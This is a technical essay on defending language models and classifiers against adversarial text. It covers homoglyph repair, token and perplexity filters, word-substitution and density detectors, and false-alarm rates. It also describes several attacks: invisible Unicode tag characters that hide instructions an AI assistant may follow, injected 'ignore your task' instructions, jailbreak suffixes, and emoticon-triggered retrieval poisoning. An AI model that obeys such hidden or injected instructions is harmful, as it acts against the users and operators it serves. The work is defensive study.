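According to the documentation of the software library *intl 0.3.0*, two strings are confusable if their skeletons are identical. "Paypal" with a Cyrillic а has the same skeleton as the all-Latin word. A program can also detect "cope" written in Cyrillic letters by comparing its skeleton with those of English dictionary words.

Skeletons are meant only for comparison. The documentation of *Unicode::Security*, another library, likens them to hash codes, which are not meant to be read. The table replaces m with "rn" because the two look alike, so the skeleton of "claim" is "clairn". A classifier given skeletons would therefore receive broken words even when the input was normal English. The m entry can cause false positives even in comparison, so the developers of the chat server Ergo removed it.

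To repair an input, a program needs a smaller table that only maps unusual characters to basic letters. Paultendo counts about 1,400 entries that map a single character to a Latin letter. NFKC already handles about 766 of these and disagrees with the table on another 31. For instance, the table maps the long s to f, which it resembles, while NFKC maps it to s, the letter it represents. A program that skips NFKC would therefore turn "ſteve" into "fteve". A program that runs NFKC first needs only the remaining 613 entries.

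The replacement also has to take the rest of the word into account. Converting every Cyrillic а to a Latin a would turn a normal "папа" into the mix of scripts that Boucher calls suspicious. Applying the table only to words that already mix scripts avoids this, but it leaves words made entirely of look-alikes to the dictionary comparison.

Developers of programming languages face a similar choice between the two methods for checking names in source code. In *C++ Identifier Security using Unicode Standard Annex 39*, rurban writes that Java, cperl and Rust successfully use the mixed-script check, while the GCC compiler has been trying out skeletons.

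### NFKC and a lookup table put to the test

In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, published in October 2026, Creanga and Dinu compared NFKC with a lookup table. They attacked a RoBERTa-based detector of machine-written text by replacing letters in machine-written English texts with homoglyphs, then counted how many texts the detector classified as human-written. When they replaced 5% of the characters, about 15 per text, the attack succeeded on 13% of the texts. The rate rose to 41% when they replaced 20%, and replacing more did not raise it further.

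They then repaired the texts with 20% replacements before passing them to the detector.

| Repair | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| none | 41% |
| NFKC | 41% |
| table of common look-alikes | 2% |

The result for NFKC follows from its definition and should hold for any model, as long as the homoglyphs come from other scripts. The 2% figure is less general because it comes from one detector and one language, and because a table can only repair characters that it contains. Creanga and Dinu also don't report what the table does to harmless texts that quote Russian or Greek.

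Repair restores the model's original answer, which may have been wrong. This detector also classified 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts as machine-written, and no change to the characters would correct those errors.

Creanga and Dinu's other experiment shows why a program should check the characters without waiting for an error message. They tested a method that extracts the verbs from a text and analyses their sequence. With 30% of the characters replaced, extraction failed outright on only 5.2% of the texts, but about 70% of the extracted verbs had changed, and the software gave no sign of a problem.

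### Counting characters per token

A tokeniser offers another check that needs no table of look-alikes. Because it splits unfamiliar strings into short fragments, broken words have fewer characters per token:

characters per token = number of characters / number of tokens

*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses this average as a filter. In the paper's example, a 613-character passage takes 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a cipher shifts every letter three places in the alphabet, the passage is still 613 characters long but takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The check adds almost no computation, because a language model has to tokenise its input anyway.

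To set the threshold, they collected about 20,000 English prompts and encoded each in five ways: the letter-shifting cipher, reversed text, digits in place of letters, and the computer encodings binary and Base64. For each tokeniser, they chose the average that best separated the normal prompts from all the encoded ones. The filter flags any text whose average is below the threshold.

| Tokeniser | Threshold | Accuracy | Implied limit on false positives |
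|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.4–99.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.4–99.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.7–99.9% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.1–99.7% | 1.2% |

Zychlinski and Kainan do not report a false positive rate, but the accuracies they report limit how high it can be. Each comparison with a single encoding contains equal numbers of normal and encoded prompts. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, the accuracy was 99.6% for four of the five encodings. Even if every error in those four comparisons was a false positive, the filter would have flagged 0.8% of the normal prompts.

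These figures apply to English prompts. Chinese and Arabic normally have far fewer characters per token, so the same threshold would flag harmless text in those languages. Zychlinski and Kainan propose using GPT-2's tokeniser to recognise such scripts first, because it often splits one of their characters into several tokens. They do not test encoded text in either language.

They also did not test homoglyphs, which usually affect only a few letters. The prize message shows how much this matters. The token splits below are illustrative, and each token includes the space before it.

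| Version | Tokens | Characters per token |
|---|---|---|
| no change | Claim, your, free, prize, now | 25 / 5 = 5.0 |
| one Cyrillic letter, in "free" | Claim, your, fr, е, e, prize, now | 25 / 7 = 3.6 |
| one Cyrillic letter in each of three words | Cl, а, im, your, fr, е, e, pr, і, ze, now | 25 / 11 = 2.3 |

All four thresholds would catch the third version and miss the second. A single homoglyph hardly changes the average in a longer text. Two extra tokens in the 613-character passage would lower the average from 4.8 to 4.7.

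Zychlinski and Kainan use a sliding window to find short odd passages inside normal text. The program averages the first five tokens, then the second to the sixth, and so on, and flags the text if any window falls below the threshold. Their example is a text that contains a Base64 passage. The window would miss the single homoglyph in the prize message, where the lowest five-token average is 3.0. A three-token window would catch it, because the average over "fr", "е" and "e" is 1.7.

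A shorter window, however, also flags rare surnames and product codes. A text of 500 tokens contains 496 windows of five tokens, so even a small false positive rate per window can produce many false alarms. Zychlinski and Kainan do not report this rate for the sliding window. The mixed-script check works better for single homoglyphs.

### Reading the text from an image

The attacks in Bad Characters exploit the difference between what a person sees and what the computer stores. One general repair is to render the text as an image, read it back with optical character recognition (OCR), and give the model the result. This doesn't require retraining the model.

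Boucher tested this on the English-to-French translator, using the 500 adversarial inputs that each type of attack had produced earlier. His program first applied the control codes, then drew each text as an image in the Unifont font and read it with Tesseract, an open OCR program that he had adapted to that font. This stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most of those that used homoglyphs. The first step, which needs no image, may account for some of this success.

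The repair lowered the BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference version, by 6.2% on unaltered text. Tesseract sometimes misread normal sentences, and it misread homoglyphs more often, so the protection weakened as inputs contained more of them. Better OCR would reduce both problems, but drawing and reading every input would still take more computation than looking characters up in a table.

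### Restricting the character set

A stricter measure is to accept only the characters an application needs. Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos (2021), in *Unicode Evil*, call this the only promising defence against their attack, EvilText, which replaces letters with similar-looking ones from across Unicode. They did not measure how much it helps. The one other defence they tried, Microsoft's spell checker, affected only the two of the attack's seven variants that do not use look-alikes. They object to training on adversarial inputs mainly because it might make the model less accurate on unaltered text. Such training would also need examples of as many kinds of attack as possible.

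They also call the restriction intrusive, because almost all websites rely on Unicode. Its effect depends on the application. A form for English product codes loses nothing by accepting only basic letters and digits, but the same rule on a public forum would exclude most of the world's languages.

Technical Standard 39 has a formula for a compromise in identifiers. If C is the set of characters that the syntax permits, the restricted set is

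C′ = (C ∩ recommended characters) ∪ exceptions

Accented letters are hard to handle with fixed character rules. EvilText can replace a plain vowel with an accented one. The mixed-script check does not flag this change because both letters are Latin, and NFKC normalization keeps the accent. Banning accented letters would block the change but also reject "résumé" and many people's names.

Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos suggest applying their table of look-alike characters in reverse, which they describe as equivalent to restricting Unicode. It is less restrictive in one respect, because the user can still submit the text. But it would strip the accents from "résumé" as well as from altered words.

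### Repairing the text or raising an alarm

Repairing an input lets a system keep working. A translation program can convert the stray letter and translate the sentence, and a user who copied the text from a badly encoded document never notices. Flagging the input interrupts that user, but it also alerts the operator that someone may be testing the system.

If a pipeline only repairs its inputs, it destroys this information. Once it replaces the Cyrillic letter in "free" with a Latin one, the message looks like any other prize message, and an operator cannot tell whether the sender has tried the same trick a thousand times. The characters-per-token check also misses the change, because the repaired word is a single token again.

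The program should log the original text before repairing it, run its checks on the original, and give the model the repaired version. A useful log entry records each change, for example "position 14, U+0435 replaced with U+0065". One replacement in a long document may be an accident, but it is hard to explain sixty as accidental, and that is the average number in the strongest effective version of Creanga and Dinu's attack.

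The operator can also submit both the original and the repaired message to the model, which takes one extra query. In the invented example, the spam probability would be 0.40 for the original and 0.97 for the repaired one. A difference that large shows that the odd character affected the model's output, which the operator couldn't tell from the character alone.

### Attacks made of ordinary words

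None of these checks detects an attack that uses ordinary words. The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" contains only basic Latin letters, so NFKC leaves it unchanged and the mixed-script check does not flag it. Even if a tokeniser split "fiennes" into three pieces, the phrase would still average 4.4 characters per token, well above the thresholds. Synonym swaps and FlipJev's suffixes pass these checks for the same reason. To catch them, a detector must test how the words fit together, for example by measuring the text's perplexity.

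Character repair therefore protects a model less if the model is also vulnerable to other kinds of attack. Creanga and Dinu also attacked their detector by swapping words, but the search found no useful swap in 49 of 50 texts. For that detector, the table of look-alikes blocked the most successful attack they had tried. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT would gain much less, since synonyms mislead them too.

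## Measuring how improbable or unusual a text is

In a trigger such as "zoning tapping fiennes", only the sequence of words is odd. A language model can measure this, since it gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity turns these probabilities into one number for the whole text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

Here n is the number of tokens and tᵢ is the token at position i. A token's surprisal is −ln p, measured in nats. A token with a probability of 5% has a surprisal of about 3 nats, and one with a probability of 1 in 22,000 has a surprisal of about 10. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal.

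### How the average hides a short perturbation

Take a text of 60 ordinary tokens at 3 nats each. One attacker appends eight nonsense tokens at 10 nats. Another inserts a foreign character, which adds two tokens at 12 nats. (The figures are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for any text.)

| Tokens measured | Total surprisal | Average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ordinary tokens | 180 | 3.00 | 20 |
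| the same text with 8 nonsense tokens | 260 | 3.82 | 46 |
| the same text with 2 tokens from a foreign character | 204 | 3.29 | 27 |
| the 8 nonsense tokens alone | 80 | 10.00 | 22,026 |

The nonsense only about doubles the perplexity of the whole text, and the foreign character barely changes it. Harmless texts differ from one another by more than this. Abad Rocamora and colleagues computed perplexities with GPT-2 and got 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". A threshold of 100 would flag even "This film is good" but miss the text with eight nonsense tokens. The examples also show that perplexity measures only how odd a text is, since a harmless typo raised it nearly eightfold and reversing the meaning less than doubled it.

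Windowed perplexity deals with the averaging problem by sliding a window along the text, as in the characters-per-token check, and flagging the text if any window's perplexity exceeds the threshold. An eight-token window that covers exactly the nonsense has a perplexity of 22,026. The foreign character's two tokens still share their window with ordinary tokens, so the perplexity is 191 in an eight-token window and 735 in a five-token one. A rare surname or a serial number can produce similar values. Longer texts again have more chances to trigger a false alarm.

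Both versions need a model whose token probabilities are available. If the attacked model's are not, a small open model will work instead, though each model needs its own threshold. One run of the language model over the text gives all the probabilities. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes the extra computation as small if the filter is part of the system that serves the model.

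### The first tests, on machine-found suffixes

In 2023, soon after Zou and colleagues published their gradient search for suffixes that affect chat models, Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas proposed using perplexity to separate such suffixes from normal queries. *SafeAligner* (2024), which used their method for comparison, computed perplexity with GPT-2 and set the threshold at the highest value in a set of plainly worded harmful requests.

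In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested both the whole-text and the windowed filter. Each caught every prompt that the search had produced. Each also let through every unaltered request in the AdvBench dataset, but this was guaranteed because the researchers had set the threshold so that none of those requests would exceed it. In a fairer test on a separate set of ordinary prompts, the windowed filter flagged about one in ten, averaged over several models, which is far too many for a filter that blocks what it flags.

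A window of ten tokens worked best on average, but the filters caught shorter attack strings less often because ordinary tokens in the same window lower its perplexity. Ten nonsense tokens at 10 nats each fill the window and give a perplexity of 22,026, while five of them with five ordinary tokens at 3 nats each give only 665.

Later tests also found perplexity effective against nonsense. The Gemini report applied a perplexity filter to emails that contained hidden instructions for the model. The filter worked extremely well on unreadable strings from a beam search and poorly on attacks written in readable language. The report gives the share of attack emails detected, but not the rate of false alarms on ordinary mail. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, studied universal phrases of two or four words that mislead a language model when it grades texts. Perplexity,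 computed with the open model Mistral-7B, separated the altered texts from the clean ones fairly well, even though the phrases were short.

The perplexity filter did much worse in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), which examined 21 texts before and after an attack called BEAST. The attack raised the average perplexity of nine texts and the maximum perplexity of only two. The unaltered texts also varied so much in perplexity that any threshold would have produced many false positives or many misses. The paper suggests using perplexity only alongside other defences.

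### Testing each word by removing it

Comparing a text with altered versions of itself avoids the problem of variation between texts. ONION (Qi et al., 2020) deletes each word in turn and recomputes the perplexity. A word is suspicious if deleting it greatly lowers the perplexity. In the worked example, deleting the word fragments around the foreign character lowers the perplexity from 27 to 20, while deleting an ordinary token leaves it at 27. These figures assume that a deletion does not change the probabilities of the other tokens. The method requires one run of the language model for each word, plus one for the full text.

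*LinkPrompt* (2024) tested a filter of this kind, based on a large version of GPT-2, against universal triggers. Its own triggers read more naturally than those of an older attack, AToP, and filtering generally reduced their success rate less than it did AToP's. In a further test with weaker triggers, the success rate rose after filtering, and the attacked model's accuracy fell heavily on both tasks. The filter evidently can remove words that the model needs. A program that only flags suspicious words would avoid this damage but would still raise false alarms.

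### A threshold that allows 1% false positives

A detection rate means little without its false positive rate, which *From Insight to Exploit* (November 2025) capped at 1%. Its two attacks, StaDec and DyDec, have a language model rewrite a message until the target misclassifies it. A third attack, CombinedAttack, injects instructions that tell the target to ignore its task. The researchers computed perplexities with Llama-2-13B-chat, set a separate threshold for each of five datasets, and used a window of five tokens because many texts were short.

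The table shows the percentage of altered texts that each filter missed.

| Altered texts | Whole text | Five-token window |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites aimed at GPT-4o | 94.4–100 | 98.0–100 |
| Rewrites aimed at Llama-3-70B | 76.8–100 | 97.8–100 |
| Injected instructions in SMS spam, Llama | 94.6 | 37.8 |
| Injected instructions in a larger spam set, Llama | 66.5 | 7.0 |
| Injected instructions in three other sets, Llama | 97.7–100 | 100 |

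The window was about as useful against the rewrites as flagging 1% of all texts at random, which would miss 99% of the rewrites. Whole-text perplexity did a little better on some of the spam.

Rewriting probably makes many of these messages less odd. In one original, the sender announces an important message "from PREMIER" and tells the reader to call a "FREEPHONE" number at once. In the rewritten version, the sender politely mentions changes to a billing process and asks the customer to get in touch. There is no reason to expect a filter for improbable text to flag the second message over the first.

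The window's results on injected instructions depended heavily on the dataset. Four of the five sets contributed only 100 texts each, so a 1% limit on false positives allows at most one. The oddest one or two harmless texts then determine the threshold, and in a set of tweets full of slang, user names and links, these may be very odd. A tester would need thousands of unaltered texts to set the threshold reliably.

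Some of the missed rewrites may not be adversarial inputs. The researchers found that the rewritten hate speech and toxic comments often seemed less aggressive, and that rewritten spam often had placeholders instead of links and phone numbers. If a message is no longer offensive, the classifier's new label is correct. The filters still failed to detect that the text had changed, but those failures mattered less.

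### Emoticons in a retrieval system

Some perturbations that look natural to people are unusual inputs for a model. *EmoRAG* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) studied emoticons, the faces people type with punctuation marks, as perturbations against a system that answers questions by first retrieving passages from a database. The retriever turns the question and each passage into embeddings and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

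In one set of experiments, five passages containing an emoticon were planted in databases of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. When a question contained the same emoticon, the retriever returned the planted passages almost every time, even if they were unrelated to the question. Questions with no emoticon or a different one never retrieved them. The main experiments put the emoticon four times at both ends of each text, but a single one at the start was nearly as effective. Of 96 emoticons tested, about 83% worked almost perfectly.

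Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to how rarely emoticons appeared in the retriever's training data. Emoticon embeddings therefore lie far from those of ordinary words and pull the embedding of the whole question towards themselves. Thirty-two volunteers, however, found emoticons unremarkable, rating them below 1.75 out of 5 for both how noticeable and how alarming they were, while garbled text scored above 4.4 on both.

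A perplexity threshold that caught most of the altered texts also flagged many clean ones. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) had reported the same problem with planted passages that contained no emoticons, and suggested that the well-written part by GPT-4 may have kept their perplexity low. Both results call for some caution because the papers name cl100k_base as the model behind their perplexities, but it is an OpenAI tokeniser and assigns no probabilities.

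Zhou and colleagues then trained a detector by fine-tuning BERT to distinguish about 760,000 passages containing inserted emoticons from a similar number of unaltered passages. Each altered passage had up to eight emoticons, drawn from a pool of about 1,500 and inserted at random places. The detector classified 99.22% of about 7,000 test passages correctly. Training it requires a large labelled dataset, but checking a text takes only one run of a small model. However, the detector was trained to recognise inserted emoticons rather than harmful intent, so it may well flag a harmless message that contains emoticons. Zhou and colleagues also point out that it covers only one class of symbols, and that training another model for every class would be expensive.

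Paraphrasing reduced the attack success rate from almost 100% to zero without a detector. GPT-4o wrote five versions of each question, which removed the emoticons, and the system combined the answers to all five. This defence requires five paraphrases and five searches per question, so it is hard to justify for every query.

### Asking a language model whether someone tampered with a text

A language model can also judge a text directly, which requires only one extra query per text and no threshold or access to probabilities. *From Insight to Exploit* tested this on the same attacks.

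When asked a simple question about injected instructions, the model found every altered text and flagged no clean one. An earlier, more complicated question, borrowed from previous work, asked whether a well-known AI safety researcher would allow the text to reach a superintelligent chatbot. With that question, the model also caught every injection, but it flagged 35% to 92% of the clean texts in four datasets of spam, abuse and false news. It flagged none of the harmless film reviews, so it was apparently judging whether the content was objectionable.

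The approach failed on rewrites. Across two target models, two attacks and five datasets, the language-model detector missed 92% to 100% of the rewritten texts and flagged up to 32% of the unaltered ones. In 19 of the 20 comparisons, it flagged a larger share of the originals than of the rewrites, so it did worse than flagging texts at random. When DyDec rewrote toxic comments to mislead GPT-4o, for example, the detector flagged 26% of the originals and 4% of the rewrites. Here too the detector seems to have reacted to offensive wording, which the attack had removed.

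### Replacing rare words with common ones

In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020), Mozes and colleagues observed that synonym-swap attacks consistently replace words with rarer ones. This makes sense, since a classifier learns little about words that are rare in its training data. Their detector, FGWS, tries to undo the swaps and checks whether the classifier's prediction depended on them.

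Write φ(x) for the frequency of a word x, and δ for the frequency below which a word counts as rare. The detector takes these steps:

1. Select every word in the text with φ(x) < δ.
2. Look up words with a similar meaning and pick the most frequent one, x′.
3. Replace x with x′ if φ(x′) > φ(x).
4. Run the classifier on the new text, and flag the original if the probability of the originally predicted class has fallen by more than a threshold γ.

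In an earlier example, the search got "Claim your gratis reward now" past the spam filter with a "not spam" probability of 0.54. Suppose "gratis" occurs three times in the training data, "complimentary" 40 times and "free" 9,000 times, and δ is 10. The detector replaces "gratis" with "free" and leaves the other words unchanged. If the "not spam" probability then falls to 0.20, the drop of 0.34 exceeds a threshold γ of 0.1, so the detector flags the message. It would make the same replacement in a harmless message about a "gratis" concert, but that message's "not spam" probability should hardly change. Raising γ lowers the false positive rate but makes the detector miss more attacks.

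This test is more specific than perplexity because a rare word alone does not trigger it. It requires word counts, a source of synonyms, the classifier's probabilities and one extra run of the classifier per text. It misses swaps that use common words and added phrases made of common words, such as FlipJev's suffixes. A word containing a Cyrillic letter is rare enough to qualify, but a synonym list has no entry for it, so the program must repair the characters first.

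The last step is harder to apply to a chat model that gives its confidence only in words, such as "80%". In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) lowered this stated confidence by up to 30% on average by changing the prompt, for example with typos and synonyms. The detector's own replacements could therefore lower the classifier's confidence even when no attacker has altered the text.

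### Looking for unusual activity inside the model

A classifier computes a long list of numbers, called features, before it chooses a class. Density-based detection models which features are normal and flags a text whose features fall where normal texts are scarce. In a simple version, the detector computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the features for each class in the training data. For a new text with features h, it then computes

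D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

for the predicted class. A large D² means a low density. The matrix Σ accounts for how much each feature normally varies.

Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently. For texts that the filter labels "not spam", the first averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the second averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A message with features (3, 1) has D² = (1/0.5)² = 4. A message with features (3, 2) has D² = 4 + (1/0.2)² = 29. If the features follow a normal distribution, 99% of ordinary messages have a D² below 9.2, so a threshold of 9.2 flags only the second message and has a false positive rate of 1%. Real filters use hundreds of features, which seldom fit a normal distribution this well. A few strange training texts can also distort μ and Σ. Robust estimates are designed to prevent this.

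In *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Yoo and Jang (2022) released a benchmark with four attacks, four datasets and four models, and a detector based on robust density estimation. The attacks all swap words for synonyms. *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification* (2022), which reused the benchmark, lists them as TextFooler, TF-adj (a stricter variant of TextFooler), PWWS and BAE. Yoo and Jang's detector had the highest AUC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered text gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unaltered one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

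Ranking first in 29 comparisons is strong evidence that this detector outperforms its rivals, but it doesn't show how useful the detector would be in practice. AUC covers every threshold, including those with false positive rates that no operator would accept. A detector can have a high AUC and still catch few attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

The method needs access to the model's internal features and a sample of normal texts. It adds very little computation per input, because the classifier computes the features anyway. It misses an altered text whose features look typical of the wrong class, which a very successful attack might produce. It can also flag a harmless text on an unfamiliar subject. The second 2022 paper treats this as a separate problem and tries to distinguish altered texts from those that are merely unfamiliar.

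### Working out which attack produced a text

A model's internal activity on an altered text may also show what kind of attacker produced it. An operator would respond differently to someone typing misspellings than to someone who has obtained the model's weights. Xie, Brophy and colleagues (2021), in *What Models Know About Their Attackers*, generated altered texts with 11 attacks on three models trained for sentiment or abuse detection. For each text, they computed the mean and variance of the model's internal activity in every layer, then trained simple classifiers on these statistics.

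The classifiers did not name the algorithm but inferred some of its properties. They distinguished white-box from black-box attacks with 74% accuracy, word changes from character changes with 75%, and attacks with linguistic constraints from those without with 78%. Guessing would give 50% in each case. A separate classifier, which used BERT's embeddings, marked the altered words with an F1 score of 0.74, compared with 0.53 for random marking. (F1 combines the share of marked words that are really altered with the share of altered words that it marks.)

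The result for access is the weakest of the three. Only HotFlip and TextBugger counted as white-box attacks, so a classifier could do well by recognising patterns specific to those two. The labels are also inconsistent. Xie and colleagues say they count attacks that use the model's probabilities as white-box, but they list TextFooler, which uses them, as black-box.

On datasets not used in training, accuracy with the properties fell to between 50% and 55%, hardly better than guessing. Classifiers that used BERT's representation of the text instead of the attacked model's activity scored 54% to 63% on those datasets. They were less accurate on familiar data, perhaps because the rare words that attacks insert seldom appeared in BERT's training data. Xie and colleagues also found that altered words were rarer than unaltered ones in several large collections of text, which agrees with the observation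 behind FGWS.

Inferring a property requires labelled examples of each type of attack, and then one run of the attacked model or of BERT per text. Using the attacked model's activity to mark individual words takes more computation, because it relies on LIME, which has to test many altered copies of the text. The method can also miss changes that are removed before detection. BERT's tokeniser, for example, removed accents, turning "îs" back into "is".

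*TCAB* (2022) set the harder task of identifying which attack altered a text. It provides more than 1.5 million altered texts that fooled the model under attack, drawn from 12 attacks on three types of model and six datasets of sentiment and toxic speech. That is enough to test whether a classifier trained to identify attacks still works on a new dataset. Such a classifier can't name a new attack, because it only has labels for the 12 it was trained on.

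## Using a detector as an alarm

A detector becomes an alarm when its result leads to an action, such as blocking a message or sending it to a reviewer. Every false positive then wastes someone's time or blocks a legitimate message. On a busy service where attacks are rare, even a good detector can produce a thousand false alarms for every attack it catches.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose a mail service handles 10 million messages a day, 100 of them are adversarial, and the detector catches 90 of those. The table shows what happens at different false positive rates.

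| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Attacks caught | Share of alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 90 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 90 | 47% |

If a reviewer needs one minute per message, the first row takes more than 200 people working eight hours a day. The last row takes one person just over three hours.

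Write π for the share of messages that are adversarial, d for the share of those that the detector catches, and f for the false positive rate. Then

share of alarms that are attacks = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

Here π is only 0.00001, so f matters far more than d. A perfect detection rate would add ten hits to each row and leave the first row at 0.1%. People often ignore how rare attacks are and wrongly assume that a detector with a 1% false positive rate is right about 99% of the messages it flags. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy.

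*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about software that watches computer systems for break-ins. It concludes that the false alarm rate is what limits such a system. The journal version adds that the required rate may be unattainable in some cases. *Intrusion Detection*, a lecture from the University of Texas at Austin, warns that people may disable or ignore a system that raises frequent false alarms.

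The table is also optimistic, because a stricter threshold normally lowers the detection rate along with the false positive rate. Few published tests come near the last row. The windowed perplexity filter that flagged one ordinary prompt in ten would flag a million messages a day here. Most test sets are also too small to confirm a very low rate. If a detector flags none of n harmless texts, its false positive rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Confirming a rate below 0.001% therefore takes about 300,000 harmless texts with no false alarms.

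### The tag-character signature

In September 2026 Microsoft described an alarm that found something quite different from what it was designed to find. Unicode has a block of tag characters, U+E0000 to U+E007F, with an invisible counterpart for each printable character of basic English text. An attacker can use them to hide instructions in an email from its recipient, while an AI assistant may still read and follow them. Microsoft wrote a signature, a fixed rule for searching messages, to find such emails.

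The first version flagged every message that contained a tag character, including harmless messages with the flags of England, Scotland and Wales. Unicode encodes the Welsh flag, for example, as a general flag symbol followed by invisible tag letters that spell "gbwls" and a closing tag. After Microsoft excluded the three flags, most of the remaining hits came from email-security gateways, mailbox providers, and researchers who were forwarding or testing messages with tag characters.

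On 8 February 2026 the signature fired on roughly 21,000 messages, and the next day on more than 1.3 million. A sample of the flagged messages contained no hidden instructions. The sender had put an invisible tag character inside financial words, so the filter received "funding" as "fun", an unexpected character and "ding". The emails offered business loans and credit lines. Finance-themed domains accounted for about 96% of the flagged volume, and about 150 of them sent most of the emails.

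The campaign sent between 1 million and 2.37 million such messages per weekday in its first phase and almost none at weekends. Volume then declined gradually before dropping sharply after 15 May. As TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used* notes, Microsoft gives two dates for the peak, 11 and 26 February, but the overall trend is clear.

The signature's precision rose overnight, although the rule had not changed. On 8 February, hardly any of its hits were known attacks. The next day about 96% were, if the campaign's overall share held that day.

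The signature worked well as an alarm on volume. Most of the hits before February were harmless, but their number was low enough for a jump to stand out, so nobody had to judge any single message correctly to see that something had started. The size of the jump is less certain than the two daily totals suggest, because 8 February was a Sunday, when bulk senders are often quiet, and a chart caption in Microsoft's account gives the earlier baseline as in the low thousands, not 21,000. Comparing each day with the same weekday in earlier weeks would avoid the Sunday problem.

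The signal was strong only because Microsoft counted hits across all senders. The busiest domain sent 30,442 flagged messages on the first day, about 2% of the total. A volume alarm would also miss the 100 attacks a day in the earlier example. Chance alone would typically move a daily count of 21,000 by about 145, more than the 100 attacks would add.

The case for using the signature as an alarm on single messages is much weaker. Other layers that did not depend on the tag characters, including sender and link reputation, spam classifiers and checks for brand impersonation, flagged over 99% of the messages, so less than 1% were left for the signature to catch. Microsoft calls tag characters a high-confidence signal because normal mail so rarely contains them, but unrelated senders still accounted for about 4% of the flagged volume. On a day with 1.3 million hits, a rule that blocked on tag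 characters alone would have stopped about 52,000 messages from those senders.

Microsoft reported these figures about its own filter. A service with fewer layers might have needed the signature more. ActiveCampaign, the marketing platform that relayed the mail, told Microsoft that its moderation system classifies messages the same way with and without invisible characters. This is only partly reassuring, since the platform evidently let millions of these messages through.

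The signature was also a poor measure of the campaign. The security company Fortra had documented the same operation in 2025, before it used tag characters, and the campaign continued after it stopped using them. An operator who watched only the signature count would have dated the campaign's start several months late and thought it had largely ended in May. Some of the sender's other habits were easier to follow. For example, about 92% of the volume in two measured weeks came from one block of network addresses, though that block also carried legitimate newsletters.

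### Who bears the false alarms

A low overall false positive rate can hide a high rate for a small group. Suppose 2% of the 10 million messages mix languages, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of these but only 0.001% of the rest. That makes 2,000 false alarms on mixed-language messages and 98 on all the others. The overall rate is only 0.02%, but 95% of the false alarms fall on 2% of the messages. The detector also tends to flag the same people repeatedly, because a person's name or language stays the same from one message to the next.

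A rule that flags invisible characters can also flag ordinary text. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025), a paper on hidden marks in training data, tested the 235 code points in Unicode's "Control" and "Format" categories, where most invisible characters are, and kept only the 130 that displayed nothing and left the layout unchanged. One of the excluded characters was the Arabic number sign, which is plainly visible. A rule that flagged both categories would flag some ordinary Arabic text, as well as every message with a line break, since a newline is a control character. Direction codes are harder to deal with, because attackers use them but a Hebrew sentence with an English product name in it may also need one to display correctly.

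Other harmless text can trigger different checks. Mathematicians use bold and script letters that NFKC changes, and Persian writers need the invisible character U+200C. A language model trained mainly on English may assign a low probability to a message that switches between English and Tagalog mid-sentence.

Measured rates for these groups are scarce, because most tests of attack detectors use English text. The closest evidence comes from detectors of machine-written text, seven of which Weixin Liang and colleagues tested in 2023. According to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), one detector labelled nearly 98% of English-test essays by Chinese students as machine-written, while the detectors rarely misjudged texts by native speakers. Liang's team attributed this to the students' simpler, more predictable vocabulary.

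An attack detector based on perplexity has the opposite bias because it flags unpredictable text. It would probably pass most of those essays and flag text by people who write in dialect or mix languages. The experiment shows how much false alarm rates can differ between two groups of harmless writers, but not which groups an attack detector would wrongly flag most often.

The gap also varies by setting. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of Kazakh, cites a replication in Czech that found no systematic bias against non-native writers. In Kazakh, the detectors wrongly flagged short human-written texts because text lengths in the training data were imbalanced. This error has little to do with the language itself, and better training data might fix it.

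La Cava and Tagarelli report an average false positive rate of 0.000 for their own detector in a test with 18 languages. This figure is not precise enough to judge whether the detector would work as an alarm on a large service, because a rate that rounds to 0.000 can be as high as 0.05%, or 5,000 false alarms among 10 million messages.

A tester should therefore measure the false-alarm rate separately for each language and for texts with many names, formulas or emojis. A few thousand harmless texts per group are too few to confirm a rate of 0.001%, but 3,000 without a false alarm would put the group's rate below about 0.1%.

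### Watching for the search itself

An operator can also watch for the search that produces an adversarial input, since it usually takes hundreds or thousands of nearly identical queries. Lv, Wang and colleagues (*BufferSearch*, 2023) say that sending so many queries makes text attacks easy for a monitor to catch, so they designed a search that uses fewer.

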